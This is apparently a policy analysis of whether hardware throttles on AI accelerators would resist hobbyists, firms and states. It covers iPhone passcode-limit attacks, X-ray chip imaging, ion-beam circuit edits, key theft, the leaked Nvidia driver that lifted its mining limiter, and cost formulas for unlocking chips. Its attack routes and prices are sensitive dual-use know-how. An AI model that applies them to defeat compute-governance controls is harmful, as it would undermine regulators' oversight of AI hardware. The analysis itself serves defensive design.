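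Six months later, Skorobogatov got past the limit on passcode guesses on the same model with less than $100 of parts (*The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, 2016). The phone kept its count of wrong guesses on a separate flash chip. He unsoldered this chip, fitted it with a connector and copied its contents. He could then guess six times, restore the old contents and guess again. Each round took 90 seconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take about 40 hours, or 20 with several cloned chips prepared in advance. A usage meter that keeps its record on a separate flash chip has the same weakness, which Werling and colleagues still found in PCs in 2026.

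The FBI paid about 9,000 times as much as Skorobogatov spent on parts, but his $100 excludes his expert labour. He had to work out an undocumented protocol, and his first exact copy of the flash chip did not start the phone because it lacked some hidden pages. He also corrupted the contents of his test chip more than once, which the FBI could not risk with its only copy of the evidence. The software method avoided that risk. According to Fortune (2016), the FBI could also use it on other iPhone 5c phones with the same operating system at no extra charge. However, iTnews' *Australian cyber security consultancy reportedly helped unlock San Bernardino iPhone* reports that it stopped working within months.

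The price a state pays for an attack is a poor measure of how hard the chip is to attack, because states also pay for speed, reliability and methods they can reuse. A firm with thousands of throttled accelerators would want the same things.

### How secrecy skews the estimates

Official statements during the iPhone case did not reliably show what was possible. The FBI's director said of copying the flash chip, "It doesn't work," four days before the government announced that it had got into the phone. Skorobogatov also notes that the FBI had asked the NSA for help and that the NSA could not break in. Outsiders cannot tell whether an intelligence agency lacks a method or won't reveal it in a criminal case.

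The FBI did not fully know its own capabilities. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) found that the director had told Congress the truth when he said the FBI could not open the phone. But a vendor that worked closely with another FBI unit was already almost 90% of the way to a solution, after many months of work. That unit's chief did not start asking vendors until a few days before the court order. He understood that his classified techniques were not to be used in criminal cases. Court records therefore tend to leave out a government's best tools, even though they are one of the few places where the public can see it open a device.

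All this makes chips look more secure against states than they are. A published attack sets a rough upper limit on what the same result would cost a state, because the state's staff can read the paper and buy the equipment, but no public evidence sets a lower limit. None of the documents about Apple or the iPhone gives the cost of a successful state attack on a chip's hardware or the failure rate of such attacks.

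Laboratories keep their failures secret too, so we should not assume that a state can break anything. The A4 abstracts claim only progress, even though the researchers had reason to make their work sound promising. The abstracts are also more than ten years old, and both chips and laboratories have improved since.

The way governments protect their own equipment gives a little more evidence of what national laboratories can do. *Tamper Resistance* describes a US wartime cipher machine with thermite charges to destroy it, and Russian code pads on paper that burned furiously. Some military devices now keep their memory chips in steel cans, with just enough thermite to destroy the chip without letting gas escape. Their designers assume that an enemy will capture the device and take it apart, and they don't rely on the chip itself to protect its data. This is weak evidence about any particular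 laboratory, since burning a chip is a sensible precaution even against an attacker who would probably fail. After a 2024 workshop that included hardware-security researchers, O’Gara and colleagues listed protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, as an open problem.

### Mapping a chip with X-rays

X-rays can reveal a circuit without anyone having to strip the chip layer by layer, but no available X-ray lens can focus on details as small as a modern transistor. Researchers get around this with ptychography, in which a computer does the work of the lens. They need a synchrotron, a large machine that bends the path of electrons travelling at nearly the speed of light so that they give off very bright X-rays. A scan has four steps:

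1. The researchers cut a tiny pillar out of the chip, or thin the chip until X-rays can pass through it.
2. They shine a narrow X-ray beam through one spot. The metal and silicon scatter the rays, which interfere with each other and form a pattern on a detector several metres away.
3. They move the sample by less than the width of the beam and record another pattern. Because the spots overlap, each part of the circuit affects several patterns, and a program can work out what structure would produce them all.
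4. They repeat this from many angles, and the program combines the results into a three-dimensional image.

*The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) describes the early results, which began with a $50 Intel processor from a local shop. In 2024 a team at the same Swiss synchrotron reached a resolution of 4 nanometres, a record at the time, according to EPFL's *X-ray world record*. In Hamburg, Gruen, Paetzold and colleagues imaged part of a commercial microcontroller, using a program that corrects for errors in the beam's position (*BeST*, 2026).

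| Year published | Chip | Finest detail | Area scanned | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Intel processor, 22 nm process | About 15 nm | Pillar 10 micrometres wide | No figure given |
| 2019 | 16 nm process | 19 nm | 40 micrometres wide | 60 hours |
| 2019 | 16 nm process | 500 nm | 0.3 millimetres square | 30 hours |
| 2024 | Commercial computer chip | 4 nm | Pillar under 5 micrometres wide | 40 hours |
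| 2026 | Microcontroller, 40 nm process | About 23 nm | 42 micrometres square | 35 hours of computing after the scan |

Aeppli, Zusman and colleagues (2020) showed that the images are good enough to identify correctly which wires connect to which in the metal layers.

Speed is the main limit. At the 2019 rate, scanning all 814 square millimetres of an H100 at 19 nm would take more than 3,000 years. Levi and Aeppli expected brighter sources and better optics to eventually supply 10,000 times as many X-rays, which would cut the scan to about four months if speed rose in proportion. The Swiss synchrotron has been upgraded since its record scan, and Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reported that the upgrade could in theory shorten a 40-hour scan to one hour.

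A throttle is a much smaller target than a whole chip. At the H100's average density, one of design C's security blocks would fit in a square about 20 micrometres wide, so a single 60-hour scan would cover it, but the scan's 19 nm resolution is probably too coarse to separate the finest wires. At 4 nm, the block would fill about 20 pillars like the one from 2024, which would take five weeks to scan at the old speed. Cutting out a pillar destroys the material around it, so the attacker would need several chips. The attacker would also have to find the block first.

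An H100 would be unlikely to work after X-ray imaging, although the technique is often called non-destructive. The X-rays in the Swiss experiments penetrated only about 30 micrometres, so an attacker would have to thin the H100's silicon from roughly 0.8 millimetres to about that thickness. Silicon that thin could hardly survive in a 700-watt processor. Heavy X-ray exposure can also deform the chip.

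X-ray imaging shows how a circuit is built, but an attacker often needs to know what it is storing or doing. X-rays do not show the voltage on a wire or the contents of working memory. The puncture that stores a 1 in an antifuse is about a nanometre deep, too small for even the highest-resolution scan on record. Imaging also cannot alter the circuit, so someone with a perfect map of a throttle would still need a laser, an ion beam or a software bug to defeat it.

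Laboratory X-ray machines resolve much less detail than synchrotrons. Most commercial ones resolve details of 300 nm to 1 micrometre, although *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray* (2026) describes one that can image 160 nm wiring. Outsiders can get access to a synchrotron by working with its staff, as Levi, of the University of Southern California, did in Switzerland. Unlike these outsiders, a state can reserve its own synchrotron for months and keep the results secret.

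### What a state has besides money

States no longer have the best laboratories to themselves. According to *Tamper Resistance*, the funded organisations in IBM's top class of attackers now include commercial competitors and university teams as well as national laboratories. Some chipmakers gave the Cambridge group samples of their rivals' products to break.

A state, however, can keep a team working on one family of chips for many years, whereas Roche and Tarnovsky each worked mostly alone. The Jamboree talks covered the iPhone 3G in 2010, the A4 in 2011 and the A5 in 2012. Such a team can reuse its tools and knowledge on each new model.

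A state can also afford to destroy more chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that leading developers train AI systems on more than 100,000 H100s. Ruining 200 H100s to practice an attack would cost about $6 million. That would be 0.2% of a 100,000-chip fleet, but 4% of the accelerators at a firm with 5,000.

Legal power over companies is useful but limited. In the iPhone case, the US government had a court order and still bought an exploit. But it was publicly asking Apple to write new software that would weaken Apple's product. A secret demand for existing design files might meet less resistance, and the public would be unlikely to hear of it.

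Key theft is better documented. The Intercept reports that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, broke into the networks of Gemalto, the world's largest maker of SIM cards, monitored its employees online and stole encryption keys in bulk. Extracting those keys physically would have required laboratory work on every card. Insiders can also sell keys, as the Walker family did, supplying the Soviet Union with US Navy key material for well over a decade.

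The evidence that states alter products before they reach the customer is less direct. Sandia researchers said they had modified Xcode, Apple's software for writing apps, so that any app written with it could send data to US intelligence. How the agencies would get developers to use the altered version is unclear. Engineers also design chips with software, so an altered design program could in principle add a hidden circuit to an accelerator. In 2012 Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported a backdoor in a chip for military use, but a manufacturer can leave such a feature in for its own testing, without any state involvement.

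X-ray imaging could help to detect hidden circuits. When Levi and Aeppli's team deliberately put a small error into a design file, the difference from the scanned chip was obvious. But inspectors face the same limits on speed as attackers, and they would have to search the whole chip, while an attacker needs to map only the throttle.

### Evidence about China

China comes up most often in discussions of state attacks on AI chips, because the US restricts the sale of advanced chips there. The Chinese commercial laboratories that reverse engineered smartcards for 30 cents a gate in 2020 had the equipment and staff to map a chip, and the government could presumably hire them or recruit their engineers. Their smartcard work doesn't establish that they could map an accelerator, which has much finer features, or edit one and keep it running.

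China also has synchrotrons and chip factories, which need failure-analysis laboratories to find defects in their chips. Chinese state laboratories can therefore probably do most of what Western university and commercial laboratories have published. In The Intercept's article, Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union similarly reasons that if US-funded researchers could find flaws in Apple's products, Chinese, Russian and Israeli researchers probably could too.

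Export controls have not cut off the supply of chips to practise on. O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence that smugglers have diverted AI chips to restricted countries on a large scale. Design information is probably harder to get, because the companies that design and make the leading accelerators are mostly in the US and allied countries. China cannot order them to hand over design files, so it would have to steal the files or work from finished chips.

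The positions are reversed for a hidden backdoor. The US has legal power over NVIDIA, so China has reason to fear that an American-designed throttle contains a backdoor only the US can use. The US would have the same worry about a Chinese design. The Intercept reports that China's government tried in 2015 to make technology companies install backdoors for its intelligence agencies.

### Which attacks scale

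Ansari's argument that even a state could not economically edit thousands of chips one at a time is a good one about work done by hand. It fails when the state obtains something it can copy:

| What the state obtains | Work on each further chip | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| An edited circuit in one chip | The whole edit again | Many separate circuits to edit |
| One chip's attestation key | The whole extraction again | A regulator that notices reused identities |
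| A key shared by every chip of a model | None | A different key in every chip |
| The manufacturer's list of chip keys | None | Keys that no one outside the chip ever holds |
| The key that signs firmware or licences | Loading a signed file | Several organisations that must all sign |
| A software-only attack on code common to all chips | Running the attack | Code that the manufacturer can update |
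| A backdoor in the design | Sending a trigger, or nothing | Audits of the design and of sample chips |

The Gemalto theft shows that giving every chip its own key is not enough if the manufacturer keeps a list of the keys. Apple's user key is safer from this kind of theft because the company has no copy. An accelerator could likewise generate its attestation key internally and reveal only the public half, so a thief at the factory would find nothing to forge its signature with.

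Physical work on a few chips can also lead to a software attack on every chip of the same type, which was the purpose of the A4 project. If a throttle's firmware stayed secure even after everyone had read it, a stolen decryption key would lose most of its value.

How freely a state can use a stolen key depends on whether it needs to hide the theft. A regulator that knows where the chips are and how many licences it has issued might notice more accelerators running than it has licensed. To avoid detection, the state would have to limit its cheating or forge the chips' reports as well. A state that has openly left the agreement can sign licences for every chip it holds.

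## Working out whether a throttle would hold

A throttle holds against an attacker if the cheapest way around it costs more than removing the limit is worth, or more than the attacker can spend. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* (2021), a paper on smartcard chips, defines security as freedom from unacceptable risk and counts a chip as extremely secure if the only successful attack would cost hundreds of millions of euros. That standard is too lenient for a throttle on a large fleet, because if a single payment of €300 million unlocked 100,000 accelerators, the attack would cost €3,000 per accelerator.

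Someone judging a throttle can work through these steps:

1. State how many chips the attacker needs to unlock and whether the attacker has to hide it.
2. List every route to more computing power, including those that involve no contact with the chip.
3. For each route, estimate the cost of finding it, the cost of repeating it and the share of chips that would survive.
4. Cross out the routes this attacker cannot carry out or afford, and take the cheapest of the rest.
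5. Compare its price with what removing the limit is worth to the attacker.

The second step is the easiest to do badly, because laboratory attacks get most of the attention. An attacker might also steal a licence key, bribe an employee, find a firmware bug, buy smuggled chips without a throttle or rent computing power abroad. Ansari adds ways to get around limits on computing without tampering with the hardware. A developer can split a training run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below a reporting threshold, or use a large unreleased model to train a smaller one that falls under the threshold.

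### The cost of one unlocked chip

The average cost of each working, unlocked chip is

*F*/*N* + (*v* + (1 − *y*)*P*)/*y*

where *F* is the identification cost, *N* the number of working unlocked chips the attacker wants, *v* the exploitation cost per attempt, *y* the share of chips that survive and come out unlocked, and *P* the price of a chip. The attacker pays *F* once and spreads it over *N* chips. Each success takes 1/*y* attempts on average, at a cost of *v* each. For every success there are also (1 − *y*)/*y* failures, and each failure ruins a chip worth *P*.

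Take an attacker who unlocks each accelerator with one ion-beam edit, and suppose *F* = $20 million, *v* = $1,000, *y* = 0.9 and *P* = $30,000. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has published the cost of such an attack on an accelerator, but there is some basis for each:

- The $20 million is 100 times what Tarnovsky's attack on the Infineon chip would have cost commercially. It should include failed projects, because an attack may never work. If a $5 million project has a one in four chance of success, the average cost of a success is $20 million.
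- The $1,000 covers an hour or two on a focused ion beam (FIB) and a day of preparation.
- Niles and Kee (2010), in *Success! Case Studies of 90+% Yield for 65nm/40nm Full-Thickness Backside Circuit Edit*, reported survival above 90%, but on chips with much larger features than an H100's. Akerson (2023), in *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit*, warns that even experts do not succeed every time.
- *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) prices an H100 at $30,000. Conference slides from SoCal Linux Expo (2026) give $30,000 to $40,000.

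For 10,000 chips, the cost of each is

$20,000,000/10,000 + ($1,000 + 0.1 × $30,000)/0.9 = $2,000 + $4,444

or about $6,400. For ten chips, the first term rises to $2 million and the second stays at $4,444, so each unlocked chip costs about $2 million. With these inputs, the attack becomes cheaper than buying new accelerators at about 780 chips.

Defeating the throttle on the whole fleet would cost about $64 million, including $33 million for ruined accelerators. That exceeds the $10 million budget assumed earlier for a firm. But a company with 10,000 throttled accelerators has $300 million worth of hardware, so its investors might well provide the extra money.

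*P* should be what a ruined chip costs this attacker. If a regulator has already switched off the whole fleet and the owner has many spare locked chips, ruining one costs the owner almost nothing, and the price per working chip falls from about $6,400 to $3,100.

### What removing the limit is worth

An accelerator throttled to 1% of its performance is nearly useless, so unlocking it is worth almost as much as a new one. GPUs rent for $5 to $12 an hour, according to the SoCal Linux Expo slides. At $5, an owner would earn back the $6,400 in 54 days, before electricity and other running costs. At a more cautious $2 an hour, it would take about four and a half months.

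A milder throttle is worth less to remove, partly because the owner can make up for it with more throttled chips. If the throttle leaves a fraction *t* of the performance, replacing what one chip has lost costs *P*(1 − *t*)/*t*, where *P* is the price of a throttled chip. At $30,000 a chip, that is $30,000 for a throttle that halves performance and nearly $3 million for one that leaves 1%. An attacker also won't pay to unlock a chip if smuggled or rented chips provide unthrottled computing power for less.

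A 95% chance of losing the chips to inspectors raises the attack's expected cost from $6,400 to about $34,900 per accelerator, which is more than a new one costs. The attack stops saving money once that chance passes about 79%. An owner who no longer cares about inspectors can ignore this added cost.

### One edit per chip or five thousand

One edit per chip could be enough to defeat designs A and B, whereas design C, with 10,000 security blocks, would need at least 5,000. The table shows the machine time for 10,000 chips, at the rental rates of $100 to $350 an hour:

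| Time per edit | One edit per chip | 5,000 edits per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 0.1 machine-years; $100,000 to $350,000 | 570 machine-years; $500 million to $1.75 billion |
| 1 hour | 1.1 machine-years; $1 million to $3.5 million | 5,700 machine-years; $5 billion to $17.5 billion |
| 10 hours | 11 machine-years; $10 million to $35 million | 57,000 machine-years; $50 billion to $175 billion |

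The one-hour figure comes from jonathan h, a participant in an online discussion of chip security. He works for TamperSec, which sells protective enclosures for AI hardware, so he has a commercial interest in people believing that circuit editing is cheap.

An hour is probably optimistic for an accelerator. *FinFET Transistor Output Drive Performance Modification by Focused Ion Beam* reports that work on a chip made on a 12 nm process required new procedures. *Focused Ion Beam Circuit Edit* says that machines for smaller features need to drift by less than 2 to 3 nm a minute. At 3 nm a minute, the beam would drift 180 nm in an hour if the operator never realigned it, which is several times the distance between neighbouring wires on the most advanced chips.

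By contrast, EAG Laboratories' *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020) reports that edits have succeeded at 7 nm and that such work takes hours and costs hundreds or thousands of dollars. The company can also repeat a proven edit on hundreds of chips, but that is far fewer than 10,000, and its customers normally supply the layout files.

Whether the throttle would hold doesn't depend much on who is right. If an edit took ten hours at $350 an hour, *v* would be about $4,000 with preparation, and the cost per unlocked chip would rise from $6,400 to about $9,800, still only a third of the price of an accelerator. With 5,000 edits per chip, the rent would come to more than the $300 million fleet is worth, even if each edit took only six minutes.

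Preparation matters more when each chip needs only one edit. If preparing a chip takes one person a day, 10,000 chips would occupy 43 people for a year of 230 working days, while the editing would need only about five operators. At $500 a day, preparation would cost $5 million, more than the machine time. For design C, preparation would add one day to about 208 days of editing on each chip.

A state could buy machines instead of renting them. It would need about 5,700 FIBs to finish 5,000 edits on each of 10,000 chips within a year. At €200,000 each, the bottom of ENISA's price range for high-end machines, they would cost €1.1 billion. Machines precise enough for an H100 probably cost far more. Running 5,700 machines day and night would take about 24,000 skilled operators, while the largest operation in RAND's scheme has 1,000 people.

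Keeping the chips working is an even bigger obstacle. For 90% of chips to survive 5,000 edits each, the operators could make at most one fatal mistake in about 47,000 edits.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021 Nvidia put a throttle on consumer graphics cards because miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up cards meant for gamers. Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver for the new RTX 3060 would recognise Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. Nvidia also launched a separate line of cards for miners, so they had a legitimate alternative.

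The limit was better protected than an ordinary driver setting. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* quotes a description of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's built-in firmware. The card accepted only software that Nvidia had signed.

Nvidia itself then released a signed driver without the full limit, less than three weeks after the card went on sale. The company said it had accidentally included internal development code that removed the limit in some configurations. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explains that the card accepted this driver as genuine and that it had no expiry date. Nvidia removed the driver from its website but could not stop people from sharing copies. Some other checks still worked, including one on the card's connection to the computer. The driver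 also ran only on Windows, whereas large mining companies preferred Linux.

Nvidia extended the limit to most of its other new cards, and makers of mining software looked for ways around it:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2021 | The mining program NBMiner raised the speed of limited cards from 50% to about 70%, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) |
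| May 2022 | The mining company NiceHash announced that it could fully unlock some cards, as reported in The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) |
| October 2022 | Nvidia dropped the limit in a new driver without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) |

Cibean, in *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*, reports that several news outlets confirmed NiceHash's claim to have bypassed the limit. The software raised one model's speed from about 80 million to more than 110 million mining guesses per second, but it did not work on two models that had a newer version of the limit. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* found that by the time Nvidia removed the limit, there was little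 reason to want it gone, because mining was nowhere near profitable even at full speed.

None of these methods involved opening a chip. For a miner who downloaded the leaked driver or NiceHash's program, *F* was zero, *v* was a few minutes of work and *y* was essentially 1. Smith estimated that an unthrottled RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day. If the limit halved that, removing it was worth around $900 a year per card.

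A signed release without the limit would defeat design A in the same way. A version ratchet would not help much, because an owner who prefers the old release has no reason to install a newer one. Firmware that stops working unless the owner renews it would reduce the damage.

Nvidia's limit was also weaker than design B because it had to detect one kind of work, whereas a meter that counts all computation works the same way whatever the computation is for. Programmers could therefore look for ways to disguise that work or to stay just below the threshold that triggered the limit.

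Still, most limited cards ran below full speed for about a year, during much of the mining boom. That might satisfy a regulator who needed only a year's delay, but it would not satisfy one who wanted to control a chip for its whole working life.

### Finding the cheapest route

Applying the formula to several routes shows that the most impressive attack may matter little. These inputs are also illustrative. The cost of finding a software bug is close to the $900,000 the FBI reportedly paid for its iPhone exploit, and the cost of stealing a key is RAND's budget for a routine operation by a leading state. The last row assumes a very generous 90% survival rate.

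| Route | *F* | *v* | *y* | Cost per chip for 10,000 | Cost per chip for ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software bug | $1 million | $10 | 1 | $110 | $100,000 |
| Glitch at each start, from a board left in the machine | $3 million | $200 | 0.99 | $800 | $300,000 |
| Stolen licence key | $10 million | $0 | 1 | $1,000 | $1 million |
| One ion-beam edit | $20 million | $1,000 | 0.9 | $6,400 | $2 million |
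| 5,000 ion-beam edits | $20 million | $500,000 | 0.9 | $561,000 | $2.6 million |

If all these routes were open, making the ion-beam edit ten times more expensive would not protect the fleet, because the owner would use the bug instead. A designer should therefore start with the cheapest route and work upwards. In design C, bugs and glitches may be much harder to exploit, which could leave a stolen key as the cheapest option. The regulator would then gain more by guarding its keys than by adding security blocks.

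For ten chips, every route costs more than buying new accelerators. Small attackers therefore have to wait until someone else has paid for the research. If a firm or university published the glitch attack, *F* would fall to zero for later attackers, and the cost per chip would drop from $300,000 to about $500.

### Verdicts on the three designs

The next table applies the procedure to all three designs. "A few" means up to ten chips and "a fleet" means 10,000. A covert attacker faces inspections, sealed circuit boards and a register of chips, while an open attacker ignores them. Secrecy makes little difference for a few chips, because an owner could report them as broken.

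The verdicts assume that the designs work as intended. Design B's meter runs in fixed circuits and keeps its records in fuses, design C has no shared signal that unlocks every block, and several organisations must sign each licence or firmware release. The verdicts also assume that nobody has already published a software bug or leaked the signing keys, either of which could let anyone defeat any of the designs. The word in brackets is the level of confidence.

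| Attacker | A: limit in signed firmware | B: counter in one security processor | C: many security blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, a few, covertly or openly | Holds until someone publishes a glitch that works (medium) | Holds until someone publishes a fault with lasting effect (low) | Holds: every chip needs thousands of successes (medium) |
| Hobbyist, a fleet, covertly or openly | Holds: the glitching boards alone cost $50,000 or more (high) | Holds: at a day per chip, the work would take 27 years (high) | Holds: thousands of successes on each of 10,000 chips (high) |
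| Firm, a few, covertly or openly | Holds: finding an attack costs more than ten new chips (medium) | Holds: the same, with a harder fault to find (medium) | Holds: both finding and repeating the attack cost too much (high) |
| Firm, a fleet, covertly | Doubtful: boards are cheap but inspectors can find them (medium) | Probably holds: broken seals and opened packages would show (low) | Probably holds: too much work per chip to hide (medium) |
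| Firm, a fleet, openly | Fails: a glitch costs about $800 per chip (medium) | Probably fails: a lasting fault could be almost as cheap (low) | Probably holds: edits cost over $500,000 per chip (low) |
| State, a few, covertly or openly | Fails: it can afford several routes and the price hardly matters (high) | Fails: one laser fault or edit could be enough (medium) | Doubtful: edits would ruin most chips, but stolen keys would not (low) |
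| State, a fleet, covertly | Probably fails: it can look for a bug that leaves no marks (medium) | Doubtful: edits leave marks, but a bug might not (low) | Probably holds: unlicensed chips could reveal that it had stolen the keys (low) |
| State, a fleet, openly | Fails: it can afford every physical route (high) | Fails: one edit per chip costs about $64 million in all (medium) | Probably holds: edits cost over $5 billion, but stolen keys would open every chip (low) |

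Some cells are marked "holds" only because the attack would cost more than the hardware is worth. A firm could probably defeat design A on ten chips, but it would spend about $3 million to unlock hardware worth $300,000. A firm that wanted those ten chips for another reason, such as embarrassing the regulator, might pay anyway.

Confidence is low in much of the table because nobody has published a physical attack on an accelerator's security processor or built design C. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more pessimistic and expects mechanisms on AI chips to have flaws that no update can repair, unless their makers put in a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The paper considers putting the verification hardware on separate devices instead, which makers could secure without redesigning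 the AI chip.

### Which inputs change the verdict most

Starting from the $6,400 example, these changes have very different effects:

| Change | New cost per unlocked chip |
|---|---|
| Chip price rises from $30,000 to $40,000 | $7,600 |
| Identification cost doubles to $40 million | $8,400 |
| Exploitation cost rises from $1,000 to $10,000 | $16,400 |
| Number of chips falls from 10,000 to 1,000 | $24,400 |
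| Share of chips that survive falls from 90% to 50% | $34,000 |
| Edits per chip rise from one to 5,000, at $100 each | $561,000 |

The number of chips matters most for a small attacker, and the number of separate successes required per chip for a large one. Survival also matters, because with the other inputs unchanged, the attack costs more than a new accelerator if fewer than about 53% of chips survive. Identification cost, the input people are most likely to dispute, has to reach about $256 million before it protects a fleet of 10,000 on its own.

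For designs A and B, whether the attacker can find a software bug and whether inspectors would catch the owner matter more than any of these numbers. A bug would make the laboratory prices irrelevant, and a high enough chance of losing the fleet can deter the owner from even a cheap attack.

The estimate for design C depends heavily on whether the blocks fail independently. If one glitch could open thousands of them together, the cost of an attack could fall from $561,000 per chip to roughly $800. The manufacturer could measure this by glitching a test chip with a few hundred blocks before committing the design to an accelerator.
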